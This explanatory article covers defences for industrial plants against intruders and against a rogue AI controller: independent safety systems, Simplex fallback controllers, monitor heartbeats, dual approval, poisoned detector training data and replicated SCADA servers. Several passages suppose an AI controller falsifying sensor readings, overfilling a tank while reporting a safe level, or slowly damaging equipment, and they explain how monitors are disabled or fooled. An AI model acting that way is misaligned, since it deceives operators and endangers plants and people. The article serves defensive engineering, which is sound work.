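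A data diode protects records that have already left the plant, but it doesn't stop a rogue controller from sending false readings. CISA advises plants to send recordings of privileged logins out of the OT network and allow no control in the other direction. If the logs follow the same route into storage that accepts new entries but no changes, a rogue controller can add false entries but can't delete earlier true ones. The storage needs different administrators from the controller, since someone who manages both could alter both.

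Finally, another computer has to detect when the monitor stops working. The monitor can send it a short signal every minute, and the receiving computer raises an alarm if several in a row are missing. If the network loses 1% of these signals at random, raising an alarm after two missing signals would cause a false alarm about once a week, while waiting for three would cause one about every two years. A company with 100 monitors would still get about one false alarm a week if it waited for three.

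An intruder who takes over the monitor may keep sending its signal, so the signal proves only that something is sending it. A better check is to give the monitor a task. For example, staff can connect an unfamiliar but harmless laptop at random times and see whether the alarm arrives. This takes effort, and staff have to make sure nobody dismisses a real intruder as another test.

### Seeing the wider pattern

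Isolated sites have a serious disadvantage, because an attack may only become recognisable when someone compares many sites. The staff of the smaller Polish heat plant blamed a contractor for the stopped turbine, while CERT Polska knew about similar events elsewhere.

Suppose each of 30 sites loses its remote connection for innocent reasons on one day in 50. Staff at any one site would see a lost connection as routine. But if five or more lose theirs on the same day, a central team has good reason to investigate, because that would happen by chance only about once in nine years. A storm or a fault at the telephone company could also cause it, but either would be easy to check.

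The central team can detect this pattern without having the power to control the sites. Each site can send its data out through a one-way link and keep its own alarms, so local staff could still detect problems if an intruder disabled the central team's monitoring. The response is slower, because the centre has to telephone a site instead of blocking the attack itself, and at an unstaffed wind farm there may be nobody to answer. Giving the centre a limited command, such as one that closes the farm's remote-access connection for an hour, may then be worth the risk, provided the farm can run without that connection. The data held at the centre could also help an intruder plan an attack, so the centre should receive only what it needs for the comparison.

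CISA advises plants to divide their networks into zones that can continue their essential work without outside connections. If a pump depends on an AI model in a distant data centre, a broken cable can stop the pump as effectively as an attack can.

### A safety system the AI can't reprogram

The safety system still has to stop the process if every monitor misses a problem. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires the safety system to be separate from the ordinary control system, but only "to the extent that the safety integrity of the SIS is not compromised" (SIS stands for safety instrumented system). The two systems may exchange operating information, and the safety hardware may also do other jobs. If such a job could interfere with a safety function, its hardware and software have to meet the same requirements as that function. Ed Marszal,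 a member of the US committee for the standard, discusses these clauses one by one in a podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis.

The standard also limits how much engineers may rely on the control system for protection. According to Kenexis, they may assume that a protective function in the control system reduces a risk by at most a factor of ten. If a control loop's failure starts the accident, Marszal says, engineers probably shouldn't count on that same loop for protection. The standard allows up to two items in any one accident scenario to depend on the control system, such as the loop that fails and an alarm that warns the operators, because the committee considered a limit of one too restrictive.

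A stricter rule makes sense for AI, because a rogue AI controller may be able to interfere with several control functions at once. A limit on the AI's commands therefore deserves little credit as protection if it runs in the same control system as the AI. Putting the AI inside the safety system would not solve this. Marszal points out that if a plant treated its whole control system as a safety system, every set point change would need formal approval, making the plant almost impossible to run. An AI that adjusts a valve every few minutes would likewise need approval for each adjustment.

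Manufacturers have increasingly connected the two systems anyway. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes several degrees of integration:

- Air-gapped systems share nothing, and often come from different suppliers.
- Interfaced systems exchange data over a simple link, usually one that can't carry ordinary network traffic.
- Integrated systems have separate logic units on a common network, and sometimes share the workstation from which engineers program them.
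- Common systems run control and safety in the same logic unit.

The association says that the security risk rises with each step towards integrating the control and safety systems. A shared workstation is a particular problem because anyone who takes it over may be able to change both systems. Closer integration also makes it more likely that the same people design and maintain both, so one person's misunderstanding can become a common-cause failure. Engineers change the control system far more often than the safety system, and keeping the two separate lets them do so without repeating all the safety checks. A common system can detect more of its own hardware faults and may suit some plants, though such systems were still rare in 2017.

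For security, the association refers to IEC 62443, another series of standards. It groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and treats every connection between zones as a conduit that the owner has to protect. Safety equipment belongs in its own zone. If an owner can't separate it, the whole shared zone counts as safety-related. Like IEC 61511, the series therefore discourages poor separation but doesn't forbid it.

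A physical key switch adds a barrier that a stolen password can't remove. On many safety controllers, engineers have to turn a key on the device before they can load a new program. This means walking to the cabinet for every change, so people sometimes leave the key in the programming position, as reportedly happened at the plant that Triton hit. An alarm that sounds whenever the key is out of its normal position would make this harder to forget. The switch is also weaker if it only signals its position to the controller's software, because malware already in the controller could ignore the signal. A switch that electrically blocks changes to the program would be safer.

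Owners also have to decide in advance what to do if they find an intruder. CISA gives the example of a compromised safety network, where shutting down early may result in a financial loss instead of a possible accident. If the intruder has reached only a disconnected engineering workstation, the plant may reasonably keep running.

### More layers, more false shutdowns

Every device that can stop a plant can also stop it by mistake. Restarting may be expensive, and frequent false shutdowns tempt staff to bypass the device. Having several devices vote on whether to stop the plant can reduce false shutdowns. Suppose each device fails to act on one in 100 demands, causes a false shutdown once in ten years and takes a day to repair. Suppose also that 10% of each kind of failure affects all the devices at once.

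| Arrangement | Fails to act once in | False shutdown about once in |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 100 demands | 10 years |
| Two devices, either can stop the plant | 925 demands | 5 years |
| Three devices, two must agree | 805 demands | 100 years |

Three devices with a vote are slightly worse than two at catching a real danger, but they cause far fewer false shutdowns. Almost all the false shutdowns that remain come from shared causes. The vote therefore gives little protection against an attacker if all three devices accept the same password or have the same software flaw. Using three different products would help, but the owner would have to train staff on all of them and keep spare parts for each.

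Another way to avoid a false shutdown is to respond in steps. Marszal gives the example of a fired heater, in which a flame heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so the safety system cuts off the fuel. To restart the heater, operators have to clear the firebox of gas and relight it, and they may have to restart other parts of the plant too. Some companies therefore delay the shutdown and first have the ordinary control system turn the flame down to a minimum, so that the heater can keep running if the flow returns.

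The delay is safe only if the tubes can withstand the heat for that long. The first step also depends on the control system, so it offers little protection if that system is compromised. The backup shutdown has to work independently of the control system.

### A simple controller behind the AI

A plant can also hand control to a simpler program before it needs to shut down. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* using two sorting programs. In his example, one program is fast, but nobody can prove that it always works. The other is slow and simple, and has been proved correct. The fast program goes first, and it may rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if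 the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

A controller's command can be hard to check for correctness because there may be no single correct valve setting. The Simplex architecture therefore checks whether the plant would still be safe after the command. A decision module chooses between a complex controller, which does not need to be trusted, and a simple safety controller. In Sha's version, the module rejects any command that might make the plant unstable and accepts the others without proof that they are correct.

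The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) illustrates this with a rover whose safety controller only brakes. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so the module has to switch before the nearest obstacle is closer than that.

The same reasoning applies to a tank. Suppose it holds 100 cubic metres and an AI controls the inlet, which lets in up to 5 cubic metres a minute. The safety controller's only action is to close the inlet valve, which takes two minutes. If the controller checks the level once a minute, up to 5 cubic metres can flow in before it reacts, and up to 5 more while the valve closes at a steady rate. It therefore has to take over at 90 cubic metres. If the valve took ten minutes to close, up to 25 cubic metres would flow in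 during that time, and the limit would be 70.

The main drawback of Simplex is that the AI may use only the part of the plant's range from which the simple controller can recover. A slow or weak safety controller therefore leaves the AI less room to improve the plant's operation. Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is complex, but its backup uses control rules from the older 747, which engineers had known for more than 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range that the backup can handle, even when the newer software is in control.

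According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple controller or the decision module, that both of these run on time, and that the simple controller works correctly despite the complex controller's faults. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all the parts run on one computer and its operating system fails, the simple controller fails too.

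Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply the design to neural networks. They use a hypervisor to divide a chip into two isolated parts. One runs the network and its large operating system, and the other runs the safety monitor, the backup controller and the connections to sensors and motors. The monitor switches to the backup when the machine approaches an unsafe state, and it can also switch when the network responds late. In their tests with a balancing pendulum and a small rover, the fallback helped prevent faults caused by the AI. These tests support the approach for small machines but don't show how well it would work in a refinery.

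Both sides also share the hypervisor, so an intruder who controlled it could alter both. Nesti and colleagues chose a single chip because many robots and vehicles lack the space, payload capacity and power for two computers. A power station or waterworks has room for a second computer, and using two machines with different administrators would remove this weakness.

Switching back and forth between controllers can also make a system unstable, Nesti and colleagues warn. If the tank's module returned control to the AI as soon as the level fell below 90 cubic metres, the two controllers might take turns every few minutes. One remedy is to return control only at a clearly safer level, such as 80 cubic metres.

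Simplex can't protect the plant from a danger that its limits don't cover. For example, an AI may slowly wear out a pump for months while staying within the permitted range. The decision module also needs its own level sensor. If it relies on one that the AI can falsify, the AI can fill the tank past the limit while reporting a safe level.

### Passwords, approvals and updates

Separating equipment gives little protection if one person or account can change all of it, so each site should have its own passwords. CISA suggests password vaults, which store privileged passwords and change them regularly. A vault makes it practical to keep different passwords for many sites, but an intruder who opens it could obtain them all. Granting access to one site at a time, and only for as long as a task takes, reduces this risk.

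A plant can require two people to approve dangerous changes. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing each engineer's account, independently of the others. If a change needs approval from two particular engineers, the attacker has a 1% chance of getting both accounts. If any two of 20 engineers can approve it, the attacker has about a 61% chance of getting at least two. With four eligible engineers, the chance is about 5%. A short list of approvers is therefore safer, but it makes it harder to find someone at night.

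Two copies of the same AI model shouldn't count as two approvers, because whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other. An AI and a person are more independent, as long as the person doesn't decide based solely on the AI's summary.

CISA recommends that engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff review changes before a manager authorises them, and that someone make a full backup immediately before and after each change. It acknowledges that this process is nearly always slower than updating office computers. The delay matters most in an emergency, when an engineer may need to act before anyone else can log in. CISA calls emergency access non-negotiable and suggests special accounts that work only for a short time and keep a detailed record of their use.

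A plant can keep much of the benefit of dual approval by requiring it only for changes that could weaken protection. One person should be able to stop a pump or tighten an alarm limit, but two should have to agree before anyone loosens the limit, changes the safety program or gives the AI more powers. IEC 62443 includes dual approval only at the highest of its four security levels and advises against it where people have to act at once, as in an emergency shutdown. If 20 changes a month each take a second engineer 15 minutes, the plant spends five hours a month on approvals. That is probably worthwhile for changes to a safety system, but it would be too much for routine set points.

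Updates need a similar limit, since a faulty file can disable every copy of a monitor at once, as CrowdStrike's did. Installing an update at a few sites first reduces the damage, but the number of sites needed depends on the fault. A trial at one site will reveal a fault that crashes every computer, but if the fault affects only one site in 50, a trial at ten sites has an 18% chance of revealing it, and a trial at 100 has an 87% chance. If a plant has two servers for the same job, staff can update one and keep the other unchanged until the first has run for a while.

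Delaying updates leaves known flaws open for longer, so the right delay differs between devices. CISA advises faster updates for remote-access systems and devices at the edge of the network, which attackers can reach most easily. A trial may not expose malicious code that is inactive at first. The code in SolarWinds' updates stayed inactive for up to two weeks, longer than many companies would run a trial.

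### Practising without the AI

Manual operation protected customers in Ukraine and at several American water utilities, but CISA warns that operators may lose the skills it requires if they rely heavily on AI. Training on a simulator helps, but it won't reveal a valve wheel that has rusted in place.

Regular manual practice on the real plant may reduce efficiency less than expected. At Yokkaichi, the AI reportedly uses about 40% less steam than manual control. If operators ran the tower by hand for one day in 30 and did as well as they did before the AI arrived, the average saving would fall to about 39%. If they did much worse, they would discover that the fallback no longer works while they could still switch the AI back on.

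Processes that are too fast or too complex for people to control by hand need conventional automation as their fallback. Staff need to keep the automation's programs up to date as the plant changes and practice restoring them. CISA advises owners to test their backups and to keep the licensed engineering software for critical equipment on site. Without that software, a plant may have a good copy of a control program but no way to load it.

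### What the December 2025 guidance asks of AI

The joint guidance on AI in OT from CISA and its partner agencies applies many of these ideas to AI.

| What the agencies recommend | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The plant sends data out to the AI, which has no standing access to the OT network | An intruder using the AI as a route into the plant | Bad advice from the AI |
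| Safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state prompt a person to step in | A problem growing before anyone notices | Approval out of habit, or false readings that mislead the person too |
| The plant can return to conventional automation or manual control | A failed or inaccurate AI stopping production | Whether the older controls and skills still exist |
| The AI has its own identity in the logs | Confusion between the AI's actions and those of a person or another machine | A controller that can alter the logs |

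The agencies also advise owners to decide in advance how poor the AI's results may become before the plant returns to a system without AI. Contracts with suppliers should let the operator switch off AI features, and owners should ask whether a product can work without a constant internet connection. New AI systems should first run on test equipment, and emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

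The guidance is voluntary and contains few numbers. It doesn't specify how far a reading may drift before a person steps in, or how quickly a plant should be able to return to manual control. Each owner has to set these limits, which is reasonable because plants differ so much, but a careless owner can set very weak ones and still claim to follow the guidance. The agencies acknowledge that current technical standards for AI mostly concern office systems and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants.

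The advice to send data only outwards suits an AI that predicts when a generator will need maintenance. An AI that controls valves also has to send commands back, so a one-way link out of the plant isn't enough. For two valves, though, it needs to send only two numbers. A small device with its own administrator can reject any other message, any value outside fixed limits and any change that is too fast. The AI then has no route to the alarm settings, the logs or the safety system, even if an intruder controls it completely.

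## Laboratory tests of detectors and of intrusion-tolerant control systems

Engineering analysis can show that a design should withstand an intruder, but not how well it works once built. Researchers have therefore tested several detectors and control systems by attacking them, mostly on small models of plants with simulated equipment. Some detectors score almost perfectly in these tests, but they would probably do worse in a working plant.

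### A detector inside the field controller

Many field controllers can't run ordinary security software, so they have little defence against a hijacked operator workstation. Das, Werth and Morris (2025), in *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers*, built a detector into the controller. The detector receives every message before the control program does and calculates 14 measures from properties such as size, timing and addresses, without reading the command in the message. It therefore doesn't depend on a manufacturer's message format, and the researchers say it also works with encrypted traffic.

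The detector has two stages. The first, trained on about 138,000 samples of normal traffic, flags anything that differs too much from them. The second, trained on labelled attacks, classifies each flagged sample by type of attack.

The researchers tested the detector on a model oil terminal while it loaded simulated tanker trucks. They assumed that an attacker had already taken over a trusted computer, and they tried six attacks: eavesdropping, cutting the operators off from the controller, falsifying sensor data, falsifying actuator data, injecting commands and flooding the controller with traffic. The detector's first stage flagged all 28,828 attack samples and raised 97 false alarms on 135,352 normal ones, a rate of 0.07%. The second stage was about 97% accurate, even on a recording it hadn't been trained on. The detector added about 2 milliseconds to the controller's replies, a small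 delay compared with the terminal's 50-millisecond deadline, and it didn't slow the control program during a 24-hour test.

The perfect detection rate is less impressive than the number of samples suggests, because the samples come from only six attack scenarios and those from the same attack resemble each other. Even if the six were a random selection from all possible attacks, detecting every one would be consistent with missing up to 39% of attacks in general. The researchers also chose one of the detector's settings by trying it on another recording of the same six attacks. The false alarm rate of 0.07% would still mean about 1,200 false alarms a day for a controller that receives 20 messages a second, although many of them might come in bursts.

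Like other network monitors, the design would miss a single harmful command of the usual size and timing. It also automatically blocks the address behind a flood of traffic or repeated injected commands, and this could cut off the operators' only workstation.

### Attack data in the training set

The first stage of Das and colleagues' detector uses local outlier factor, a method that checks whether a new sample lies in a sparser region of the training data than its neighbours do. This works only if the training data reflect normal operation. But engineers often assemble such data from old plant records, which may include an unlabelled attack or values that an intruder changed.

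Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how mislabelled training data affects detectors. They trained 11 detectors on normal data from SWaT, a widely used dataset from a scaled-down water treatment plant. They then retrained them after adding attack samples labelled as normal, equal to between 1% and 10% of the original training data. The table gives the results for five detectors. The F1 score combines the share of attack samples that a detector flags with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1.

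| Detector | F1 with clean data | Attack samples missed with clean data | Largest drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reconstructs sequences | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |

Several of the detectors that scored best on clean data had the largest drops in score. Adding only 1% reduced the score of local outlier factor from 0.88 to about 0.40.

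For example, suppose the training data for a tank contain 10,000 normal level readings between 40 and 60, and someone adds 100 readings of about 90 from an attack. The nearest-neighbours detector in the study measures the distance from a new reading to the fifth-closest training reading. For a new reading of 90, the added data reduce that distance from about 30 to almost zero, so the attack looks normal. The average of all the training readings moves only from 50 to 50.4, so a detector that relies on the overall pattern would still flag 90 as unusual. Principal component analysis, which summarises the data by their main patterns, has a similar advantage.

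The detectors that better withstand contaminated records miss more attacks when the records are clean, so the choice depends on how much the owner trusts the plant's records. If scores fall by the largest amounts in the table, principal component analysis has a better expected score than local outlier factor when the chance of contamination is above about 10%.

However, the study may exaggerate the danger. For most detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random, so readings taken moments apart could appear in both the training and the test data. The added attack samples therefore came from the same attacks that the detectors later had to find. In a plant, an unlabelled attack in the old records might do less to hide a different attack. They also tested only one dataset and tuned some detectors more thoroughly than others. Adding random noise to normal samples had little effect,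 but they tried only one noise level.

Contaminated training data are one weakness, and other experiments have shown that attackers can sometimes evade detectors that perform well on ordinary test data.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

An attack that looks normal to one detector may leave clear traces elsewhere. Shibbir and Tosh (2026) tested this in *ProvICS* by recording several kinds of data at once, including provenance, a record of which programs started other programs, opened files or sent data to an address. This record can link an unusual login to a changed control program hours later.

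The test plant was a simulated chemical reactor with a real, low-cost computer as its field controller. The researchers recorded 48 hours of normal operation and then 22 hours that included four attack campaigns with 32 labelled events. In one campaign, an insider replaced the control program, falsified sensor data and later erased the records. In another, the altered control program continued to create unsafe conditions after the attacker left, without further traffic from outside.

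Provenance alone revealed 24 of the 32 events, network commands 22 and physical measurements 17. Adding the three anomaly scores together revealed all 32. The combined detector also flagged 1.4% of normal one-minute periods, or about 20 a day. A small plant could perhaps check 20 alarms a day, but a company with 50 such controllers would have about 1,000 a day.

Some of the detections may be due to chance, because Shibbir and Tosh counted an event as detected if the detector flagged any one-minute period that overlapped it. A false alarm would coincide with a 40-minute event about 43% of the time. Most of the events were much shorter, judging by the number of process records, so chance probably explains only about two of the 32. They also tried several other ways of combining the data, and a stricter one found 29. They describe their plant, which had a single field controller, as representative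 rather than large-scale.

Running several detectors together is harder than these results suggest. Lenz, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS*, point out that each detector needs its own training data and tuning, and that it is unclear how to combine their alarms. In an invented example of this difficulty, three detectors each catch 70% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of normal minutes, independently of each other.

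| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector on its own | 70% | 14 a day |
| Any of the three | 97% | 43 a day |
| At least two of the three | 78% | 3 a week |
| All three | 34% | 1 in two years |

Real detectors specialise, so requiring two of three to agree is a worse compromise than it looks. If only the process monitor can detect a slow change in temperature, the other two will always outvote it.

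Lenz and colleagues therefore tried to cover the whole plant with one model. Their first approach had to sort continuous measurements, such as temperatures, into a few categories, and the best way to do this depended on how they measured success. They also tried a large language model, hoping to avoid manual tuning. Using it to monitor the whole SWaT process required more than the 96 gigabytes of graphics memory they had. When they gave the model smaller parts of the process, it raised alarms almost constantly in all but one, and they couldn't determine the reasons for its alarms.

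### Why a good score may not carry over to a plant

Attacks are far more common in test data than in a plant. About 12% of the SWaT samples in Ozbek and colleagues' study came from attacks. On data like these, if a detector flagged 80% of attack minutes and 1% of normal ones, about 92% of its alarms would be correct. In a plant that suffers one hour-long attack a year, the same detector, with the same error rates, would raise 48 correct alarms and more than 5,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct, and staff might soon stop believing them.

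A plant also lacks the labelled attacks that researchers use to set the alarm threshold. Its owner can use normal data to estimate how many false alarms a given threshold would raise, but can only guess how many attacks it would miss.

Normal operation also changes, which can cause false alarms. Lenz and colleagues simulated the same control system with a wired connection and with a wireless one disturbed by radio interference. On one link, the average time between messages stayed at about 46 milliseconds, but the standard deviation rose from 0.37 with the wired connection to 1.47 with the wireless one. If the timings are normally distributed, a detector that flags anything more than three wired standard deviations from the wired average would flag about 0.3% of messages over the wired connection and about 45% over the disturbed wireless one. Maintenance, a new product or a change of season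 could have similar effects on other detectors.

A single score for a whole dataset also hides differences between attacks. *Towards Selecting Threat Appropriate Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lenz, Weidmann and Henze, 2026) compared four detectors on data from a model water distribution system. A detector that monitors the process scored 0.62 overall, and one that monitors message timing scored 0.20. But on attacks that flood the network, the timing detector scored 0.87 and the process detector 0.55. These scores measure how well a detector finds attacks and don't penalise false alarms.

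The researchers suggest that plants share reports of current threats and choose their detectors accordingly. They acknowledge that switching completely to a specialised detector could cause a plant to miss other attacks, and propose giving that detector more weight in a vote instead. An owner could usefully start by asking a supplier for results by type of attack and for the number of false alarms a day at a similar plant.

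### A decoy power company

Tests with recorded data can't show whether an intruder would remove the monitor. In 2018, the security company Cybereason investigated this with a honeypot, a decoy system built only to attract attackers. It resembled a large electricity company's substation, with an office network and a control network separated by a firewall. Three servers were reachable from the internet and had weak passwords. SecurityWeek's *Honeypot Highlights Danger to ICS Systems From Criminal Hackers* reports that a black-market reseller found the decoy within two days. According to Barak and Rustici of Cybereason, the presumed buyer logged in ten days after the launch and began looking for a way into the control network.

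The company also used the decoy to test its own monitor. Intelligent CISO, a trade magazine, reports that Cybereason first installed the product in a way that made it easy to remove, then with some protection but less than it recommends to customers. The intruders disabled it both times. Cybereason then installed it as recommended, and the intruders couldn't disable it.

This only weakly supports the advice to protect a monitor's settings and accounts. Each installation had just one trial, and a monitor that intruders could disable 19 times out of 20 would still survive a single trial one time in 20. Cybereason was also testing its own product, and both the product and attackers' methods have changed since 2018.

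Rustici's comment on the intruders may be more useful to defenders. He said that disabling the security tools on one server "made a lot of noise" and would have attracted a security team's attention in a real company.

*Hardening Honeypots for Industrial Control Systems* describes two deployments of a decoy electricity grid in which attackers disabled the monitoring tools. The remaining logs were too incomplete for the researchers, at the Naval Postgraduate School in the United States, to reconstruct either attack. They then built a version that stored detailed security logs at a separate site and ran four more experiments with it.

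### How many servers have to agree

A stronger design would keep the plant running correctly even after an intruder has taken over one of its main servers. An ordinary spare SCADA server can't guarantee this, because it helps only if the main server stops, and a compromised server may keep running and send false commands.

Spire, a SCADA system from Johns Hopkins University and the company Spread Concepts, uses several copies of the central server, called replicas. They have to agree on each update before they act on it. Babay, Schultz and colleagues (2019), in *Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid*, give the required number of replicas as

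n = 3f + 2k + 1,

where f is the number of compromised replicas the system must tolerate and k is the number that may be out of service for repair at the same time. For one of each, this gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

The formula comes from the number of replies the system can wait for. A compromised replica may stay silent, and one under repair can't answer, so the system can count on only n − f − k replies, which is four when there are six replicas.

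The system must also prevent two groups of four from approving contradictory decisions, such as opening and closing the same breaker. Any two groups of four among six replicas share at least two members. At most one of these is compromised, so at least one honest replica belongs to both groups, and it won't approve both decisions. With five replicas, the system could wait for at most three replies. Two groups of three might share just one replica, and if that replica were compromised, it could approve a different decision in each group.

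In general, two groups of size n − f − k share at least 2(n − f − k) − n = n − 2f − 2k members. They must share at least f + 1 members to ensure that at least one shared member is honest, so n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1.

| Compromised replicas (f) | Replicas under repair (k) | Replicas needed (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 12 |

Six identical servers would still be a poor defence, because an intruder who found a way into one could use it on all of them. Spire's developers therefore randomize the layout of each replica's program without changing what it does. The full design also regularly takes each replica offline and restores it to a clean state with a newly randomized version. If every replica is restored daily, an intruder who needs five days to break into each version never holds two at once, but one who needs only a few hours might.

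### Spire against a professional attack team

In spring 2017, a team from Sandia National Laboratories attacked Spire and a commercial SCADA system at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The organisers had set up the commercial system according to NIST's recommended practices. Spire had four replicas, enough to tolerate one compromised server but not to repair another at the same time. It managed one real field controller with seven simulated breakers, along with ten simulated controllers. Once the test began, Spire's developers could watch but not intervene.

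The attackers started in the office network. Within a few hours, they got past the commercial system's firewall and took control of its field controller. After the organisers gave them direct access to the control network, they also sent false updates to the operators' screen and blocked the correct ones.

From the same starting point, the attackers made no progress against Spire in a couple of hours, so they asked for direct access to its control network. Over two days, they tried to impersonate other machines and overload the network, but Spire kept working. On the third day, the organisers gave them increasing control of one replica, eventually including full administrator rights and the source code. They stopped that replica from communicating and later altered its software, but they couldn't disrupt the system as a whole.

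The result is strong evidence that the two systems differed in security, but weaker evidence that replication caused the difference. Babay and colleagues attribute Spire's success on the first two days largely to encryption and careful network settings. They had also placed the field controller behind a protective device, connected by its own cable. A conventional SCADA system could use many of these precautions. Only the third day tested whether Spire could tolerate a compromised replica, and the researchers say the attackers might have succeeded with more time.

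The attackers also found a flaw in the public version of Spire's communication software, but it had no effect because Spire switches off the flawed part in its intrusion-tolerant mode. A similar flaw in a part that every replica used might have affected them all.

The exercise also included a machine-learning network detector, which had learned normal traffic from one day's recording. SERDP-ESTCP, the US defence programme that sponsored the project, states that the detector caught all the attacks. This is hard to confirm, because Babay and colleagues write that the attackers may have tried things that nobody could observe directly. The sponsor's summary doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

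### From a test site to a power plant

In early 2018, the developers installed Spire with six replicas at a Hawaiian Electric power plant that was no longer generating but still had active control systems. It ran for six days without interruption, controlled three real breakers, and displayed changes faster than the plant's commercial system. The trial tested whether Spire could work in a plant but did not test its security, because nobody attacked it.

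Both trials required a week of preparation on site, including new operator screens for the equipment. SERDP-ESTCP considers resistance to change the main obstacle to wider use. Babay and colleagues likewise found that they had to earn the engineers' trust before they could install anything, and expect adoption to be gradual.

Later work extends the idea to protection relays, which have much less time to agree. *Real-Time Byzantine Resilience for Power Grid Substations*, by Bommareddy, Qian and colleagues, sets a limit of a quarter of a power cycle, or 4.167 milliseconds on a 60-hertz grid. Das and colleagues' detector adds 2 milliseconds, which would use up almost half of that. Sandia tested the substation version in 2022 with relays from Siemens, GE and Hitachi Energy, according to the Johns Hopkins DSN Lab's *Real-Time Byzantine Resilient Systems*. In *ByzSec* (2024), Bonebrake, Sebastian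 Cardenas and colleagues describe what they consider a cost-effective design for relays on the high-voltage grid.

### What replication cannot stop

The formula assumes a limit on the number of compromised replicas, but an attacker may exceed it. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of compromising each of six replicas before its next repair. If the chances are independent, the chance of compromising two or more is about 0.15%. If half of each replica's 1% chance comes from attacks that work on every replica, the figure rises to about 0.54%. Randomizing a program's layout makes some shared attacks less likely, but it doesn't correct a mistake in the program's control rules or a flaw in the underlying operating system.

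Replicas can also agree on something false. Spire treats the state of the field controllers as the truth about the plant, so if too many replicas lose their data, they can recover the plant's current state by querying the equipment. But if a field controller reports that an open breaker is closed, all six replicas will accept the report. Detecting the error requires a separate measurement or a check against other readings, such as the residual test.

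A valid but harmful command is just as difficult to handle. If an intruder takes over an operator's workstation and sends an order to open a breaker, the replicas may agree on the order because their agreement procedure doesn't test whether it is harmful. The same applies to an AI controller that sends its commands through Spire.
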